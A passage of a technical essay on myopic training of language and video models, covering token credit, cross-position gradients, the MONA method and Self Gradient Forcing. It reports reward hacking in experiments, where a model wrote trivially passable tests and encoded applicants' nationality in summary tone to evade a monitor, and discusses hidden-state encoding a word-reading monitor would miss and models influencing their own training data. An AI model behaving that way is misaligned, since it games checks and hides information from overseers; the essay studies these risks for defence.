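The 0.375 is the true rate at which the expected reward rises with $h$. When each token is scored only on its own reward, training still raises $h$. As a side effect, "yes" becomes more likely at position 1, because both predictions depend on $h$. So removing token credit removes the direct incentive to choose early tokens for their consequences, but early tokens can still change.

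Thinking Machines used this kind of scoring. The reward for each token was the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, with a discount factor of zero. The company says the student optimizes the next token "with no consideration for future tokens". This is true of the choice of tokens but not of the computation behind them, because the published code samples a text and then runs a forward and backward pass over it, with no sign of a stop-gradient between positions.

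(Stop-gradients do appear in this method for another purpose. The reward contains the student's own probability, and developers usually treat it as a constant when computing the update. Zhao and colleagues show that this is harmless for the reward above but biases the update for some other ways of comparing student and teacher.)

It is unclear how much performance the missing token credit costs. Thinking Machines found no practical improvement from discount factors above zero. *β-OPSD* (2026) compares the two kinds of credit in a related method, with the same target and the same samples, and return-to-go did better on three sets of competition mathematics problems:

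| Average accuracy | Own reward only | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 49.44% | 50.56% |
| AIME 2025 | 32.78% | 38.33% |
| HMMT 2025 | 13.06% | 16.67% |

The methods differ in other ways, so the two findings need not conflict. Neither comparison blocks the cross-position gradient, which leaves its contribution unmeasured.

Immediate scores can also reflect where a token is likely to lead. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan is 0 because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable by then. The student could thus learn to avoid the early mistake from the penalty on those tokens, without any credit from the end of the text.

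### Rewards limited to single steps

Some safety researchers have deliberately combined short-sighted training with far-sighted scores. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval as a defence against multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its developers would not want. At each step $i$, in situation $s_i$, the agent learns to maximize

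$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a_i$ and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how things actually turn out.

A step here is a whole response rather than a single token. In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, with up to 4,096 tokens for each response. It earned one reward for valid tests and another for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the code also reinforced the earlier tests, and the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. When it was asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA received the same rewards but wrote more varied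 tests and code that sorted the list.

In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The applicant's nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, the highest average reward possible without using nationality (70% at +1 and 30% at −1).

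Within a response, MONA keeps both token credit and the cross-position gradient. Between responses, it removes token credit and probably the cross-position gradient too, but for a different reason. Farquhar and colleagues split each run into single-step episodes and put the text from the first step into a new prompt for the second. If the model processes that prompt as a separate sequence, as their description suggests, it computes new hidden states for the text, so no gradient flows back into the computation that generated it.

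Neither *MONA* nor a blog post about it with the same title, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, discusses gradients through attention. In the comments on the post, one author says the paper focuses primarily on not propagating rewards backwards in time. The paper also proves that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state and rewards but not later ones. The proof uses a diagram of states, actions and rewards, without hidden states, so it covers what the agent's actions are for but not how training changes the computation behind them.

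This could matter if developers applied the same rule to one long sequence. Suppose the loan model writes its summary and makes its decision in the same sequence. A mask hides the original application during the decision, but the model can still attend to the summary's hidden states, which it computed while the application was visible. Single-step rewards would not reward the summary's wording for leading to a profitable decision, but the decision's reward would train the model to encode the applicant's nationality in the summary's hidden states. A monitor that reads only the words could find nothing wrong. Starting a new prompt for each step, or adding a stop-gradient between steps, would remove that training signal.

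Single-step scoring also fails if the score depends on later outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of the summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it, the agent again learned to encode nationality, because its reward for the summary now depended on that decision.

### A video model with and without the gradient

Autoregressive video models allow a direct test of the cross-position gradient on sequences the model generated itself. These models generate a video one frame or short group of frames at a time, starting each frame as random noise and removing the noise in several passes. The model then runs once more on the finished frame to compute keys and values, which it caches and attends to when generating later frames.

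The Self Forcing method trains such a model on its own videos but treats the cache as frozen. The loss on a later frame can improve how the model reads the cache for that frame, but not how it wrote the earlier entries. This resembles the stop-gradient after the key and value multiplication that Rofin and colleagues used on text. Self Forcing is more restrictive in one respect, because a myopic language model still learns from a prediction at every position, while the pass that writes the video cache has no loss of its own. That pass shares its weights with the denoising passes, so training can change how the model writes the cache without any gradient that reflects whether the cache is still useful.

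Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self Gradient Forcing*, restore the missing gradient with two passes. In the first, the model generates a video as usual, with no gradients. The software records the finished frames and the noisy inputs from one randomly chosen stage of noise removal. In the second pass, the model takes these recordings as fixed inputs and recomputes the keys, values and predictions for all frames in parallel. Gradients from later frames can now reach the computation that writes the cache. The second pass reproduced the first closely, with an average relative error of 1.4% over 96 comparisons. (The authors acknowledge that Solaris, a video model of multiplayer Minecraft, had used a closely related procedure.)

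Self Gradient Forcing keeps the recorded frames fixed, so a later loss improves the model's earlier computation but does not train it to generate an earlier frame that would be easier to continue. Scoring each token on its own reward has the same effect. Language-model training often includes the gradient from later losses to earlier computation without a special method, because developers sample a text and then process all of it again to compute the update.

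Keeping gradients through the original cache would be the obvious alternative, but the software would have to store the intermediate results of each cache entry until every later frame had used it. In Zhuang and colleagues' test this ran out of memory, whereas the two-pass method added about 10% to peak memory and 13% to training time:

| Training method | Peak memory | Stable memory | Time for five steps |
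|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen cache | 79.01 GB | 79.01 GB | 10.39 s |
| Self Gradient Forcing | 87.01 GB | 63.73 GB | 11.71 s |
| Gradients through the original cache | Out of memory | Out of memory | – |

All the models trained on five-second windows. At that length the two methods produced videos of broadly similar quality, but differences emerged when the models went on for 60 or 240 seconds. These are scores for 240-second videos generated frame by frame, from two kinds of earlier training:

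| Measure | Consistency distillation, frozen | Consistency distillation, with gradient | Teacher forcing, frozen | Teacher forcing, with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 0.967 | 0.976 | 0.965 | 0.972 |
| Background consistency | 0.964 | 0.971 | 0.965 | 0.968 |
| Image quality | 0.632 | 0.690 | 0.701 | 0.718 |
| Amount of motion | 0.599 | 0.385 | 0.669 | 0.648 |

People preferred the new method in all ten comparisons that Zhuang and colleagues ran, with more than 1,900 judgments in total. Its share of the preferences was 30 to 49 percentage points higher than the frozen cache's.

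The drop in motion makes the automatic scores harder to interpret, because a video in which less happens is easier to keep consistent. Zhuang and colleagues reply that the frozen-cache videos contain sudden scene jumps and distorted objects, which the measure counts as motion. Less motion cannot fully explain the higher consistency, since subject consistency also improved in the 60-second videos that followed teacher forcing, where motion rose from 0.647 to 0.730. The gains were also uneven. When models generated several frames at a time after consistency distillation, subject consistency at 240 seconds rose only from 0.939 to 0.942, and image quality fell slightly.

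No gradient connected frames more than five seconds apart, but the benefit lasted for minutes. Learning to write a useful cache over a short stretch evidently helped over much longer stretches too.

### Consequence-blindness on model-written text

Pretraining on human text is consequence-blind because people wrote the text before the model predicted it. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, training is no longer fully consequence-blind when models influence their own training data. The post gives two conditions under which this can happen: the data are correlated with the model's behaviour, or the model believes that the correct prediction is correlated with its behaviour. The problem will probably grow, according to the post, as language models write more of the available text and as developers train them to recognize that they are AI assistants.

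A model trained to predict its own output may have no independent right answer. Suppose a model writes "colour" 30% of the time and "color" 70%, and developers train the next version only on that output. The most accurate prediction for "colour" is then 30%. If the first version had written "colour" 80% of the time, the most accurate prediction would have been 80%. Adding human text can provide an independent answer. If half the data come from people who write "colour" 60% of the time, the model's rate rises from 30% to 45%, then to 52.5%, and approaches 60% over successive versions.

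Even so, each update in this example only moves the prediction towards the stored text. The gradient has no term for how the new prediction will change the next version's data. But the text does depend on the model, so a model that represented this process could also represent its outputs as a way to influence what it will later learn.

According to the post, removing model-written text would not fully solve this, because a model trained only on human text might still detect that its own output differs from human writing. Adding more model-written text could teach a model how language models usually behave, but the model might infer that it is different from them. Some readers doubted that a model would identify itself as an AI without prompting, since training would penalize such statements unless they appeared in the data. Others said they had seen this happen, but nobody in the discussion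 gave a reproducible test.

The post's argument is about supervised training, so it applies most directly to stored text. Its condition that the data depend on the model's behaviour also holds when the model trains on fresh samples, although the post does not analyse that case. With fresh samples, an early token changes the later text on which the model is scored, but the update does not account for this influence if each token is credited only with its own score. The argument does not cover reinforcement learning with an end reward, which credits tokens for that reward and so is sensitive to their consequences by design.

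Training on stored text can restore token credit if developers select the text by outcome. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, and developers keep the 200 with correct answers and train on them by next-token prediction. Every token in a kept solution becomes more likely, including early tokens that helped only by leading to a correct answer. If the current model wrote the solutions, the first update points in the same direction, on average, as a policy gradient with $A_t=1$ for every token in a correct solution and 0 for every other token. The loss is still the ordinary summed per-token loss, but selecting solutions by outcome rewards the model for the consequences of its tokens.
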